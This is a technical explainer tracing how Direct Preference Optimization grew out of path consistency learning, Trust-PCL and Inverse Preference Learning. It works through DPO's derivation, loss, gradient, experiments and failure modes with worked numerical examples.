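Path consistency learning (PCL) trains a policy $\pi_\theta$ and a value network $V_\phi$ to make the left side of the identity as small as possible. For one decision with a reference policy, the loss is

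$$\mathcal{L}(\theta,\phi) = \tfrac{1}{2}\, C(x,y)^2, \qquad C(x,y) = r(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)} - V_\phi(x).$$

If C is positive, the reward is higher than the policy and value together imply, and gradient descent raises both the output's log-probability and the value. If C is negative, gradient descent lowers both. The value network learns β log Z(x) by regression, which avoids summing over outputs to compute the partition function.

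In the three-output example with β = 1, suppose that training overshoots and reaches the optimum for β = 0.5. The reward minus the log-ratio is then 2.61 for the first output, 1.61 for the second and 0.61 for the third, when all three should be 1.03. If V is correct, the first two errors are positive and the third is negative, so training moves probability away from the third output, which has the highest reward, until the three values agree.

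If the output y is sampled from the current policy, the average update to θ has the same direction as an ordinary policy gradient on the KL-regularized objective, with V as a baseline. But the identity holds for every output, so the data can also come from an older policy or a human expert. DPO can train on a fixed set of answers for the same reason.

For a sequence of actions, adding the one-step equations makes the intermediate values cancel. Without a reference policy, this gives

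$$\sum_{k=0}^{n-1} \gamma^{k}\big[r(s_k,a_k) - \beta \log \pi^*(a_k|s_k)\big] = V(s_0) - \gamma^{n} V(s_n).$$

The equation applies to any sequence of actions if the environment is deterministic. In a random environment it holds only on average, and squaring the error for a single observed outcome introduces a bias. Text generation avoids that problem because adding a chosen token to an answer always produces the same new text.

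Nachum and colleagues also proposed Unified PCL, which merges the usual actor and critic into one model by computing the policy and the value from a single Q-network, as IQ-Learn later did. DPO instead combines the policy and the reward in one model.

PCL and Unified PCL were tested on a random decision tree of depth 20 and on tasks such as copying, reversing and adding strings of symbols, where agents earned a reward for each correct symbol. PCL performed about as well as A3C, a standard actor-critic algorithm, on several easy tasks and better on the harder ones. Unified PCL was slightly worse than PCL on some easy tasks but as good as or better than it on the difficult ones. Adding ten expert sequences to PCL's stored data greatly improved its results on the hardest problems.

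These tasks resemble language generation in that a recurrent network writes one symbol after another. Two of the four authors, Mohammad Norouzi and Dale Schuurmans, had also worked on reward-augmented maximum likelihood for translation and speech. Still, PCL observes r directly and has to learn V. If two answers to the same prompt have known rewards, subtracting their one-step equations removes V and suggests the loss

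$$\Big[ r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2) - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_1|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_1|x)} + \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_2|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_2|x)} \Big]^2.$$

PCL compares each sequence with its observed rewards. DPO compares two answers to the same prompt, using only a person's choice between them. Because it has no measured difference in reward to match, it puts the difference between the answers' log-ratios into the Bradley-Terry model.

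### Trust-PCL

The reference policy enters in Nachum, Norouzi and colleagues (2017), in *Trust-PCL*, which appeared five months after the first paper. It adds a limit on how far the policy can move from an earlier version, $\tilde\pi$. With the optional entropy bonus set to zero, the one-step relation is

$$V(s) = \mathbb{E}_{r,s'}\Big[ r - \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(a|s)}{\tilde\pi(a|s)} + \gamma V(s') \Big].$$

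This equation later appeared in the appendix to the MPO paper. Nachum and colleagues credit John Schulman and colleagues with noting earlier that such consistencies hold with relative entropy, another name for KL divergence. The additions by Nachum and colleagues include the multi-step version with both penalties, its use as a limit on policy changes, and a method for setting the temperature.

For text, γ = 1, the value after the last token is zero, and the reward arrives only at the end. Summing the relation over all tokens cancels the intermediate values, as in Sequence Tutor, and gives

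$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y|x)}{\tilde\pi(y|x)} + V(x),$$

which is the inversion in DPO if $\tilde\pi$ is the fixed reference model. Yang and colleagues later used the same token-level relation to explain DPO. In both cases, the log-ratio for an individual token equals its reward only up to a difference between two values.

Trust-PCL also states the closed form for whole episodes. For deterministic problems without discounting or an entropy bonus,

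$$\pi^*(\tau) = \frac{1}{Z}\, \tilde\pi(\tau)\, e^{R(\tau)/\beta}, \qquad Z = \mathbb{E}_{\tau\sim\tilde\pi}\big[e^{R(\tau)/\beta}\big],$$

where R(τ) is the total reward. Here the formula serves to choose β. Given a sample of episodes and their rewards, one can estimate the divergence of the optimum from $\tilde\pi$:

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi^*\|\tilde\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{\tau\sim\tilde\pi}\Big[ \frac{R(\tau)}{\beta}\, \frac{e^{R(\tau)/\beta}}{Z} \Big] - \log Z.$$

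The user sets a KL limit, as in REPS, and the algorithm searches for the β that brings this estimate as close as possible to that limit.

The estimate uses the latest 100 episodes, so it can never exceed log 100, or 4.6 nats. Some settings that Nachum and colleagues tried correspond to limits of 5 or 10 nats for an episode of 1,000 steps, so the search can't reach its target at those settings. They found that the procedure worked well in practice even though their tasks violated its assumptions.

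The reference is a running average of past network parameters, which corresponds to a policy from roughly 100 training steps earlier. It changes as the policy improves, as in REPS and MPO, whereas DPO's reference is fixed.

Nachum and colleagues compared Trust-PCL with their own implementation of TRPO on simulated robots. They tuned both algorithms and averaged the best four of five runs, which probably inflates both algorithms' scores. The scores are the best average rewards in the first ten million steps.

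| Task | TRPO | Trust-PCL |
|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 4,344 | 7,057 |
| Swimmer | 288 | 297 |
| Hopper | 3,517 | 3,805 |
| Walker2d | 2,838 | 5,027 |
| Ant | 4,348 | 6,104 |

Another TRPO implementation reached 6,029 on Walker2d, so Trust-PCL's lead on that task is uncertain. Trust-PCL's clearest advantage was that it could reuse old experience. When Nachum and colleagues changed its settings to rely mostly on fresh data, it still earned high rewards but needed far more interaction with the environment. Raising the KL limit made training less stable, and Nachum and colleagues concluded that the original PCL, which has no KL limit, would fail on these tasks.

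Their policies were single-peaked Gaussians, which generally cannot satisfy the identity for every action. They replaced the squared loss with the Huber loss, which grows more slowly for large errors and so keeps them from dominating. They report that this change was crucial for stability.

In 2021, Han Guo and colleagues applied PCL to language generation in *Text Generation with Efficient (Soft) Q-Learning*. They treated a language model's raw token scores as Q-values, much as Unified PCL does, and trained on path consistency with automatically computed rewards. Among other things, they used the method to find prompts that steer another language model. They were using the identity for text two years before DPO, but still to get a policy from a known reward, and their loss did not involve human comparisons.

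### Preferences and relative entropy

Preference learning had met the exponential policy update even before PCL. In *Model-Free Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2016), Christian Wirth, Johannes Fürnkranz and Gerhard Neumann combined comparisons between trajectories with relative entropy policy search. Their algorithm repeats two stages. It first estimates a utility function that accounts for the recorded preferences, then uses the estimate as the reward in a REPS update:

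$$\pi_{\text{new}}(a|s) \propto \pi_{\text{old}}(a|s)\, \exp\big(\hat A(s,a)/\eta\big),$$

where $\hat A$ is the advantage under the estimated utility and η is the temperature. The KL limit has a second purpose here. It preserves variety in the robot's behaviour, so that later comparisons are between trajectories that really differ.

Wirth and colleagues tested the algorithm on control problems and aimed to learn from a small number of preferences. The 2016 paper contains the main components of DPO, preference data and a policy of exponential form. But its algorithm first estimates a utility from the preferences and then derives the policy from that utility. DPO would require solving the update for $\hat A$ and substituting the result into the preference model, so that the utility needs no separate estimate. Another difference from DPO is that the REPS reference changes each round.

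According to Rafailov and colleagues, preference-based reinforcement learning algorithms generally use this two-stage design, explicitly estimating a scoring function before optimizing it.

### Inverse Preference Learning

The closest approach came out in the same month as DPO and from the same university. Hejna and Sadigh (2023), in *Inverse Preference Learning*, took the relation between rewards and Q-functions from IQ-Learn and applied it to preferences. Their method, IPL, compares two segments of behaviour, $\sigma_1$ and $\sigma_2$, each a series of states and actions. The probability of preferring the first is

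$$p(\sigma_1 \succ \sigma_2) = \sigma\Big( \sum_{t\in\sigma_1} r_Q(s_t,a_t) - \sum_{t\in\sigma_2} r_Q(s_t,a_t) \Big), \qquad r_Q(s,a) = Q(s,a) - \gamma\, \mathbb{E}_{s'}[V(s')],$$

where σ without a subscript is the logistic function. A Q-network thus replaces the reward network in the Bradley-Terry model.

In the KL-regularized version, μ is the policy that produced the stored data, and the value function is

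$$V(s) = \beta \log \sum_a \mu(a|s)\, e^{Q(s,a)/\beta}.$$

The value function V is β times a log partition function, and Inverse Preference Learning (IPL) trains a separate network to estimate it. IPL alternates between updating V and adjusting Q with the preference loss. It then obtains a policy by regression with weights $\exp((Q-V)/\beta)$, as in advantage-weighted regression (AWR).

The loss also needs a penalty on large rewards. Comparisons don't determine the overall level of the rewards, so without a penalty Q can keep growing during training. Removing the penalty reduced the score on one Hopper dataset from 73.6 to 10.4 and the success rate at moving a can from 57.6 to 13.8 percent.

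Hejna and Sadigh tested IPL on human preferences that Changyeon Kim and colleagues had collected for simulated robots. Each task had only 100 or 500 comparisons between segments of 50 or 100 steps. The table compares IPL with a separate reward model, which Hejna and Sadigh tuned themselves, and with Kim and colleagues' Preference Transformer, whose reward can depend on earlier events. Scores are averages over five runs.

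| Task and data | Reward model | Preference Transformer | IPL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, replay data | 70.2 | 84.5 | 73.6 |
| Hopper, with expert data | 103.0 | 69.0 | 74.5 |
| Walker, replay data | 68.8 | 71.3 | 59.9 |
| Walker, with expert data | 109.1 | 110.1 | 108.5 |
| Lift a cube, skilled operators | 98.8 | 91.8 | 97.6 |
| Lift a cube, mixed operators | 90.0 | 86.8 | 87.2 |
| Move a can, skilled operators | 76.4 | 69.7 | 74.8 |
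| Move a can, mixed operators | 53.6 | 50.5 | 57.6 |

IPL had a higher average score than the separate reward model on only two of the eight tasks, came within a few percent on four, and was well behind on two. But its results varied less between runs, with an average standard deviation of 4.8 compared with 8.2. It also beat the Preference Transformer on five tasks with less than a tenth as many parameters. These results support the claim that one can do without a reward network, but not that doing so improves the average score.

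Most of these experiments used a version of IPL without the log partition function. That version estimates V with implicit Q-learning, which allowed a direct comparison with earlier work. Hejna and Sadigh tested the KL-regularized version on four of the tasks. It did better on three and slightly worse on the fourth.

An appendix to the IPL paper describes DPO as the special case of IPL in which the two segments being compared are single decisions from the same state. Setting the next-state value to zero gives $r_Q = Q$. The inversion then expresses Q in terms of the optimal policy, and substituting this into the Bradley-Terry model cancels Z(x) and gives the DPO loss. The version of the paper with this appendix also cites work from October 2023, so the appendix is not evidence that Hejna and Sadigh had derived DPO independently in May.

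When $r_Q = Q$, as in this special case, the Q-network is an ordinary reward model, so IPL would still fit Q to the preferences and then extract a policy in a second step. For language models, substituting the policy's log-ratio for Q removes that second step, a difference the appendix does not discuss. The two losses match exactly only if IPL's penalty on large rewards is also dropped.

For longer segments, that substitution doesn't remove the values. With γ = 1, a segment's total reward equals β times its summed log-ratios, plus the value of its first state, minus the value of its last. Two clips of a walking robot usually begin and end in different states, so these values remain in the comparison. Two complete answers to one prompt begin in the same state and end with a value of zero, so the values don't affect the comparison. This makes language easier than robotics for this method, although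 Hejna and Sadigh worked on robots and named language as future work.

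## The derivation of DPO in May 2023

Two complete answers to one prompt share the same partition function, so comparing their rewards removes it. Rafailov and colleagues used this fact to turn the exponentiated-reward policy into a training loss for preference pairs. They start by taking the logarithm of the formula for the optimum:

$$\log \pi^*(y|x) = \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x) + \frac{r(x,y)}{\beta} - \log Z(x).$$

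Solving for the reward gives the inversion:

$$r(x,y) = \beta\, \ell^*(x,y) + \beta \log Z(x), \qquad \ell^*(x,y) = \log \frac{\pi^*(y|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)}.$$

For a given prompt, the answers with the highest rewards are those whose probability the optimal policy raises by the largest factor relative to the reference policy. But the equation still contains the intractable Z(x), so it cannot be used alone to compute the reward of a single answer.

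The Bradley-Terry model needs only the difference between two rewards. Substituting the inversion for each of them gives

$$p(y_1 \succ y_2|x) = \sigma\big( \beta\, \ell^*(x,y_1) + \beta \log Z(x) - \beta\, \ell^*(x,y_2) - \beta \log Z(x) \big).$$

The two copies of β log Z(x) cancel:

$$p(y_1 \succ y_2|x) = \sigma\big( \beta\, \ell^*(x,y_1) - \beta\, \ell^*(x,y_2) \big).$$

The right-hand side contains only probabilities that language models can calculate. Suppose the optimal policy doubles the probability of $y_1$ and halves that of $y_2$, so that the first ratio is four times the second. At β = 1, people must prefer $y_1$ by odds of 4 to 1. At β = 0.1, the odds are only $4^{0.1}$, or about 1.15 to 1. A slight preference therefore produces a large change in the policy when β is small.

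Z(x) also cancels when people rank several answers. The Plackett-Luce model treats a ranking as a series of choices, first the best answer from the whole list, then the best of the remainder, and so on. At each step, the probability of choosing an answer is its exponentiated reward divided by the sum of the exponentiated rewards of the answers still available, so Z(x) cancels. Rafailov and colleagues give a version of DPO for such data.

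### The loss and its gradient

To train a model, Rafailov and colleagues replace the unknown $\pi^*$ with a policy $\pi_\theta$ and choose its parameters θ to make the recorded preferences as probable as possible. If $y_w$ is the preferred answer and $y_l$ the rejected one, the DPO loss is

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)}\Big[ \log \sigma\big( \hat r_\theta(x,y_w) - \hat r_\theta(x,y_l) \big) \Big].$$

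This is the reward-model loss of Stiennon and colleagues, with $\hat r_\theta$ in place of the reward model's score. Rafailov and colleagues call $\hat r_\theta$ the implicit reward. It is β times the log-ratio of the policy to the reference model:

$$\hat r_\theta(x,y) = \beta\, \big[ \log \pi_\theta(y|x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x) \big].$$

Each pair requires four log-probabilities, because the policy and the reference model each score both answers. Suppose the policy gives the preferred answer a log-probability of −42 and the rejected one −50, while the reference model gives −45 and −49. The log-ratios are 3 and −1. At β = 0.1, the implicit rewards are 0.3 and −0.1, the margin is 0.4, and the loss is −log σ(0.4) = 0.513.

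The derivative of log σ(u) is 1 − σ(u), which equals σ(−u). The reference model's probabilities don't depend on θ, so the gradient is

$$\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L} = -\beta\, \mathbb{E}\Big[ \sigma\big(\hat r_\theta(x,y_l) - \hat r_\theta(x,y_w)\big)\, \big( \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_w|x) - \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_l|x) \big) \Big].$$

Gradient descent raises the log-probability of the preferred answer and lowers that of the rejected answer. Each pair's gradient is weighted by the probability, according to the implicit rewards, that a person would choose the rejected answer. Training usually starts with the policy equal to the reference model, so every implicit reward is zero and every weight is 0.5. After that, DPO gives more weight to pairs it still ranks in the wrong order. A pair's weight is 0.88 if the rejected answer's implicit reward is 2 higher than the preferred answer's,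 and 0.12 if it is 2 lower.

The appendix to the DPO paper swaps the two answers when deriving the gradient, and the resulting formula would give the largest weights to pairs that the model already ranks correctly. The main text has the correct formula. Lambert also gives the correct version in *Lecture 6* and works through each sign.

The weight is also the only part of the gradient that contains the reference policy. Without it, DPO would be a form of unlikelihood training, which raises the probability of preferred answers and lowers that of rejected ones. Rafailov and colleagues tried unlikelihood training on summarization, and the model filled its summaries with long repetitions of the word "when". They attribute this to lowering the rejected answers' probabilities without constraint. In DPO, the weight shrinks toward zero as the margin grows, so a correctly ordered pair has less and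 less influence.

### Recovering the rewards in the three-output example

In the earlier example, the rewards were 0, 1 and 2. Now suppose nobody knows them, but a very large number of people compare the outputs in pairs, and their choices follow the Bradley-Terry model. About 73 percent prefer the second output to the first, 73 percent the third to the second, and 88 percent the third to the first.

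For each pair, let p be the share of people who prefer the higher-reward output, and let u be that output's implicit reward minus the other's. The derivative of the average loss with respect to u is σ(u) − p, where σ(u) is the predicted share. Training therefore widens the margin u when the predicted share is too low and narrows it when the share is too high. The loss is lowest when every predicted share matches the observed one, which requires margins of 1, 1 and 2.

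These margins alone don't determine the log-ratios. At β = 1, let c be the log-ratio of the first output, so that the others are c + 1 and c + 2. The policy's probabilities are then $0.5e^c$, $0.3e^{c+1}$ and $0.2e^{c+2}$, which add up to $2.793e^c$. Since probabilities must add up to one, c = −log 2.793 = −1.027.

| | Output 1 | Output 2 | Output 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference probability | 0.500 | 0.300 | 0.200 |
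| Probability after DPO | 0.179 | 0.292 | 0.529 |
| Log-ratio | −1.027 | −0.027 | 0.973 |
| Log-ratio plus log Z | 0 | 1 | 2 |

DPO has found the exponentiated-reward policy, and the log-ratios are the original rewards minus log Z. Z never appeared in the loss. Requiring the probabilities to add up to one had the same effect as dividing by Z, and a language model meets this requirement automatically because its last layer normalizes the probabilities of the possible next tokens.

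The comparisons do not determine β, so developers still have to choose how far the policy may move. At β = 0.5, the same preferences require log-ratios twice as far apart as at β = 1, and DPO reaches the optimum for that β. Ziegler and colleagues could adjust β during training to reach a target divergence, but Lambert points out that in DPO the final divergence follows from the dataset and the chosen β.

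### Equivalent rewards and Theorem 1

Not every reward function can be written as a log-ratio. If the three outputs have rewards of 10, 11 and 12, for instance, no policy has these numbers as its log-ratios, because all three outputs would have to be more probable than under the reference policy. Rafailov and colleagues show that restricting rewards to log-ratios still allows the same preference distributions and optimal policies.

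They call two reward functions equivalent if their difference depends only on the prompt:

$$r'(x,y) = r(x,y) + f(x).$$

Two rewards are equivalent if they differ only by a function f(x) of the prompt. Equivalent rewards predict the same preferences, since f(x) cancels when two responses to the same prompt are compared. They also have the same optimal policy, because adding f(x) to the reward multiplies both $\exp(r/\beta)$ and Z(x) by $\exp(f(x)/\beta)$, which cancels in the quotient. For example, rewards of 0, 1 and 2 for three responses to a prompt are equivalent to rewards of 10, 11 and 12.

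Theorem 1 of the DPO paper is that every class contains a reward of the form $\beta\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ for some policy π. It assumes that β is positive and that the reference policy gives every answer nonzero probability. Subtracting β log Z(x) from any reward r gives a reward in the same class, because the subtracted term depends only on the prompt. By the inversion, this new reward equals β times the log-ratio of r's optimal policy to the reference.

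There is only one such reward in each class. If $\beta\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ and $\beta\log(\pi'/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ differ by f(x), then $\pi' = \pi\exp(f(x)/\beta)$. Summing both sides over all answers gives $1 = \exp(f(x)/\beta)$, so f(x) is zero and the two policies are the same. This reward is the member of the class for which

$$\sum_y \pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)\, \exp\!\big(r(x,y)/\beta\big) = 1.$$

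In the example, the rewards are −1.027, −0.027 and 0.973. DPO fixes the level of the rewards by making the partition function equal to 1, whereas earlier RLHF work set their average to zero.

Fitting a policy with the DPO loss and fitting an unrestricted reward model are thus the same maximum-likelihood problem in different variables. With enough comparisons, a sufficiently flexible model and exact optimization, DPO and two-stage RLHF produce the same policy. Theorem 1 shows only that the right policy is among the candidates, not that training a finite network on a limited set of pairs will find it.

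Rafailov and colleagues also use the theorem to explain why PPO can be unstable. Subtracting β log Z(x) from the reward does not change PPO's optimal policy, but omitting this term can make the gradient estimates noisy. RLHF systems approximate the term with a trained value network, which can be hard to optimize, or with the reward of a human-written answer, which is in effect a single-sample estimate. DPO does not need either approximation. The argument is plausible, but the paper supports it with algebra and does not measure the noise.

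### What the paper inherited and what it added

The formula for the optimum, its inversion and the Bradley-Terry loss were in print before 2023. Rafailov and colleagues contributed a new way to combine them. They trained a policy on human comparisons by treating its log-ratio to a fixed model as the reward. They describe their "key insight" as the mapping between rewards and optimal policies, which turns a loss on rewards into a loss on policies. Path consistency had needed observed rewards, and earlier preference-based algorithms had needed a separate scoring function.

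The related-work section of the DPO paper covers RLHF, preference-based reinforcement learning and dueling bandits, in which an algorithm learns from comparisons between the actions it chooses. It doesn't discuss path consistency or IQ-Learn, even though Stefano Ermon worked on both IQ-Learn and DPO. This omission suggests that the inversion came from rearranging the known optimum rather than from adapting those methods, but the evidence is weak because the literature review is short.

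### How the three lead authors arrived at it

Rafael Rafailov, Archit Sharma and Eric Mitchell, all at Stanford, contributed equally to the paper. According to their statement of contributions, Sharma raised the possibility of replacing PPO with weighted regression in early discussions, and Rafailov, talking with Mitchell, proposed autoregressive reward models. Rafailov then derived the DPO objective and proved its theoretical properties, and Mitchell wrote the first implementation and ran the first experiments. Sharma wrote the initial analysis connecting DPO with weighted regression and unlikelihood training. Ermon, Christopher Manning and Chelsea Finn supervised the work and suggested ideas and experiments.

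Both lines of discussion lead naturally to DPO. Advantage-weighted regression begins with the exponentiated-reward policy, so anyone considering it as an alternative to PPO has the formula to hand. The statement doesn't define "autoregressive reward models", but the term usually means models that score an answer token by token and add up the scores. The log-ratio of two language models has exactly this form:

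$$\log \frac{\pi_\theta(y|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)} = \sum_t \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_t|x,y_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t|x,y_{<t})},$$

where $y_t$ is the token at position t and $y_{<t}$ is the text before it. A person looking for a reward that is a sum of token scores, with the formula for the optimum already on the table, would be close to the inversion. That reconstruction is an inference, but it fits what Sharma later recalled.

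In December 2023 the three presented the paper at NeurIPS, where it was a runner-up for the best-paper award. Latent Space's *NeurIPS 2023 Recap* (2023) includes a recorded conversation with Sharma at their poster. Asked where the idea came from, he said they had been looking at this kind of equation when Rafailov did some algebra and suggested that they might "completely skip the RL part". He also gave a more general motive, which was that RLHF learns several things in sequence and removing one of the steps can bring a large gain.

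Sharma said that Finn had urged them to pursue the idea quickly, because somebody else might publish it or it might lose its relevance. He said they put the paper together in the three weeks before the conference's submission deadline. Rafailov and colleagues also presented a version at a workshop of another conference, ICML, that year.

According to the automatic summary in Recall's *Stanford CS234 I Guest Lecture on DPO* (2024), the group had found PPO difficult to get working on their own research problems, which gave them a practical reason to look for something simpler. Lambert recalls that in May 2023 many groups were also struggling to build open versions of RLHF, and that most supposedly aligned models had received only supervised training. Developers then took until about the autumn to find the data and settings that made DPO work well.

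Sharma added at the poster that John Schulman, who led the development of PPO, had tried DPO and said it worked. One open question was how to extend it to reward models trained on more than pairwise preferences.

### Reward against divergence

The first experiment in the DPO paper measured how well each algorithm solved the KL-regularized problem. The task was to continue the opening words of a film review in a positive tone. Rafailov and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2-large on reviews, sampled four continuations for each of 25,000 openings, and formed all six possible pairs from each set of four. A sentiment classifier supplied the true reward, which determined the better continuation in each pair.

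*Direct Preference Optimization* trained 22 models, varying β for DPO and the target divergence for PPO. Every 100 steps, it measured the average reward and the KL divergence from the reference model. The exponentiated-reward policy has the highest reward possible at any given divergence, so plotting reward against divergence shows how close each algorithm comes to the best trade-off. DPO achieved a higher reward than PPO at every divergence.

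DPO outperformed even a version of PPO that received the classifier's scores directly, so errors in a learned reward model cannot explain the whole gap. PPO must have fallen short of its own objective, as it had for Ziegler and colleagues in 2019. The size of the shortfall depends on PPO's settings. Rafailov and colleagues tuned PPO and used large batches of 1,024 samples. According to Recall's summary of the Stanford lecture, they reported that drawing more answers per prompt improved results by reducing noise.

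The experiment does not test whether rewards are recovered exactly. The classifier always chose the higher-scoring continuation, however small the difference, whereas the Bradley-Terry model assumes that the lower-scoring one is sometimes preferred when the scores are close. Training on such labels could teach the model implicit rewards that rank the continuations correctly, but not the true gaps between their scores.

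### Summaries, dialogue and human judges

For summarization, Rafailov and colleagues used the Reddit posts and human preferences that Stiennon and colleagues had collected. They trained DPO and PPO models from the same supervised version of GPT-J, which has six billion parameters. GPT-4 compared each model's summaries with ones written by people. At a sampling temperature of 0, DPO won about 61 percent of these comparisons and PPO about 57 percent.

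The sampling temperature, which is separate from β, controls how random a trained model's output is. At 0, the model always takes the most probable next token. The two win rates therefore describe a single answer per prompt, whereas the theory concerns the whole distribution of answers. At higher temperatures, PPO's win rate could fall to that of the untrained GPT-J, while DPO's fell much less. Rafailov and colleagues had hardly tuned β for DPO, so its best result might have been higher with more tuning.

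The researchers also asked volunteers to compare summaries, partly to check GPT-4's judgment. In every comparison, one of the summaries came from PPO at temperature 0, its best setting.

| | DPO, temperature 0.25 | Supervised model, temperature 0.25 | PPO, temperature 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of human responses | 272 | 122 | 199 |
| Win rate, human judges | 58% | 43% | 17% |
| Win rate, GPT-4 asked for a concise summary | 54% | 32% | 12% |
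| Win rate, GPT-4 without that request | 47% | 27% | 13% |
| Agreement between humans and GPT-4 (concise) | 67% | 79% | 85% |
| Agreement between humans | 65% | – | 87% |

If the 272 responses were independent, the margin of error on DPO's 58 percent would be about six points, putting the low end of the range just above an even split. Some responses concerned the same pair of summaries, so the true uncertainty is probably larger. GPT-4's choice between DPO and PPO also depended on the wording of the question. When the question didn't ask for concision, GPT-4 chose PPO more often, and Rafailov and colleagues noticed that it also chose longer and more repetitive summaries than people did. They used the concise wording for their main results. The study is stronger evidence that DPO was at least as good as PPO on this task than that it was clearly better.

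They then tested both models on news articles, which neither had trained on. GPT-4 chose DPO's summaries over the reference summaries 36 percent of the time at temperature 0, compared with 26 percent for PPO. DPO did better even though only PPO had trained on additional Reddit posts without preference labels, which might have helped it generalize.

The last experiment used 170,000 dialogues from Anthropic, each ending in a preferred and a rejected reply. An unknown model had written the replies, so no natural reference policy existed. Rafailov and colleagues made one by training Pythia-2.8B, an open language model, on the preferred replies. They wanted the replies to be reasonably probable under the reference policy, although Z(x) cancels even if the replies come from another source. Of the computationally efficient methods, only DPO produced replies that GPT-4 preferred to the dataset's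 preferred ones.

DPO also did about as well as a method that generated 128 replies and kept the one that a learned reward model scored highest. This method was a rough stand-in for PPO, because the publicly available PPO model for these dialogues did no better than the base Pythia-2.8B model with any prompt or temperature tested. The paper therefore doesn't directly compare DPO with a working PPO model on dialogue.

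## Where the inversion holds and where it fails

Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025), in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, proved that DPO and two-stage RLHF have the same solutions, regardless of the number of comparisons, under three assumptions. The reward model and the policy's log-ratios must be able to express the same rewards, the policy class must contain the optimal policies, and optimization must be exact. For that shared solution to be the exponentiated-reward policy for people's actual rewards, the problem itself must also meet some conditions:

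- Preferences follow the Bradley-Terry model.
- The comparisons link all the outputs that matter.
- The policy class contains the optimum.
- The problem has a single step, or several steps with no randomness between them.

Preferences that don't fit the Bradley-Terry model and gaps in the data harm both DPO and two-stage RLHF, though not always equally. A limited policy class or a random environment can make DPO the worse of the two.

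### Preferences that fit no reward

The Bradley-Terry model gives each answer one number, so it cannot represent a cycle of preferences. Suppose three equal groups of labelers rank three answers in the orders A, B, C; B, C, A; and C, A, B. Two-thirds of the labelers then prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A, respectively. With equal numbers of comparisons for each pair, the best-fitting rewards are all the same, so both methods leave the reference policy unchanged. Swamy and colleagues consider the model unreasonable for data that combine many raters, and suggest preference models that allow cycles.

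The Bradley-Terry model also has a finite optimum only if labelers sometimes disagree. If every labeler prefers the third output to the second, the DPO loss keeps falling as the second output's probability shrinks toward zero, whatever the value of β. A reward model has no finite optimum on such data either, but developers can rescale its scores before the second stage, as Ziegler and colleagues did, and the KL penalty then limits how far the policy moves. DPO has no intermediate stage where developers could do this.

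### Outputs that nobody compared

Suppose that labelers in the three-output example compare only the second and third outputs, and 73 percent prefer the third. At β = 1, the DPO loss is lowest when the third output is (0.2/0.3) × e = 1.812 times as probable as the second. The loss doesn't depend on the first output, so all of these policies fit equally well:

| Output 1 | Output 2 | Output 3 | Reward of output 1 that would make the policy optimal |
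|---|---|---|---|
| 0.179 | 0.292 | 0.529 | 0 |
| 0.494 | 0.180 | 0.326 | 1.5 |
| 0.900 | 0.036 | 0.064 | 3.72 |

The last column assumes rewards of 1 and 2 for the other outputs. Training a reward model on these comparisons leaves the first output's reward just as uncertain. If each output has its own adjustable score and training starts from the reference policy, DPO with gradient descent ends at the middle row. Two-stage RLHF ends there too if all the reward scores start at zero. Both give the worst output almost three times its optimal probability.

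A neural network's outputs share parameters, so training on one pair also changes the probabilities of answers that nobody compared. The DPO loss contains only the recorded answers, so it does not directly penalize a large shift of probability to other answers. Reinforcement learning samples from the current policy, so its KL penalty applies to whatever the policy produces. For example, if the reward model scores the first output between 0 and 2, the optimal policy gives it a probability of at most 0.617, which rules out the last row. Swamy and colleagues credit Yuda Song and colleagues with proving in 2024 that DPO needs broader data than online methods for this reason.

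Developers do observe probability leaving the recorded answers, including the preferred ones. Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues (2024), in *From r to Q*, explain this with the identity

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\text{ref}}}\Big[\beta \log \frac{\pi(y|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)}\Big] = -\beta\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{ref}} \,\|\, \pi).$$

The average implicit reward of the reference model's answers is zero at the start of training and negative once the policy differs from the reference model. In the full three-output example, it is −0.327 at the optimum. Developers often train the reference model on the preferred answers first. If the reference model reproduces the distribution of those answers, DPO must then lower their average log-probability, even while it increases their log-probability relative to that of the rejected answers.

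On Reddit summaries, the implicit rewards of both preferred and rejected answers fell when supervised training came first. Without it, the preferred answers' implicit rewards stayed above zero. The exact optimum has the same property, so the fall is not in itself a fault. The risk is that probability moves to answers outside the data, about which the comparisons provide little information.

### A policy class that misses the optimum

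The derivation of DPO allows the policy to be any distribution. A language model has far fewer parameters than there are possible answers, so its log-ratios can represent only a small subset of reward functions. Gopalan, Ray Chowdhury and Banerjee (2025), in *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It*, show which member of this subset DPO selects. For each pair of answers, let n be the number of comparisons, p* the true share of people who prefer the first answer, and $p_\theta$ the share that the policy's log-ratios predict. With unlimited data in these proportions, DPO minimizes

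$$\sum_{\text{pairs}} n\; \mathrm{KL}(p^* \,\|\, p_\theta).$$

If the policy can represent the true rewards, every term can be zero and the counts make no difference. Otherwise DPO is misspecified, meaning that no setting of its parameters matches the process that produced the data. It must then fit some preferences badly, and the counts determine which ones.

Gopalan and colleagues give an example with three responses, whose rewards are 1, 2 and 0. The reference policy is uniform. The trained policy has a single parameter θ and gives the responses probabilities proportional to $e^{\theta}$, $e^{-\theta}$ and 1. Raising θ makes the first response more likely and the second, which has the highest reward, less likely. At β = 10, the results are as follows.

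| Pairs that dominate the data | θ | Probability of the best response | Average reward | Reward minus KL penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First and third | 0.100 | 0.301 | 0.968 | 0.935 |
| First and second | −0.050 | 0.350 | 1.017 | 1.009 |
| Second and third | −0.200 | 0.402 | 1.073 | 0.941 |
| All pairs equally | −0.043 | 0.348 | 1.014 | 1.008 |

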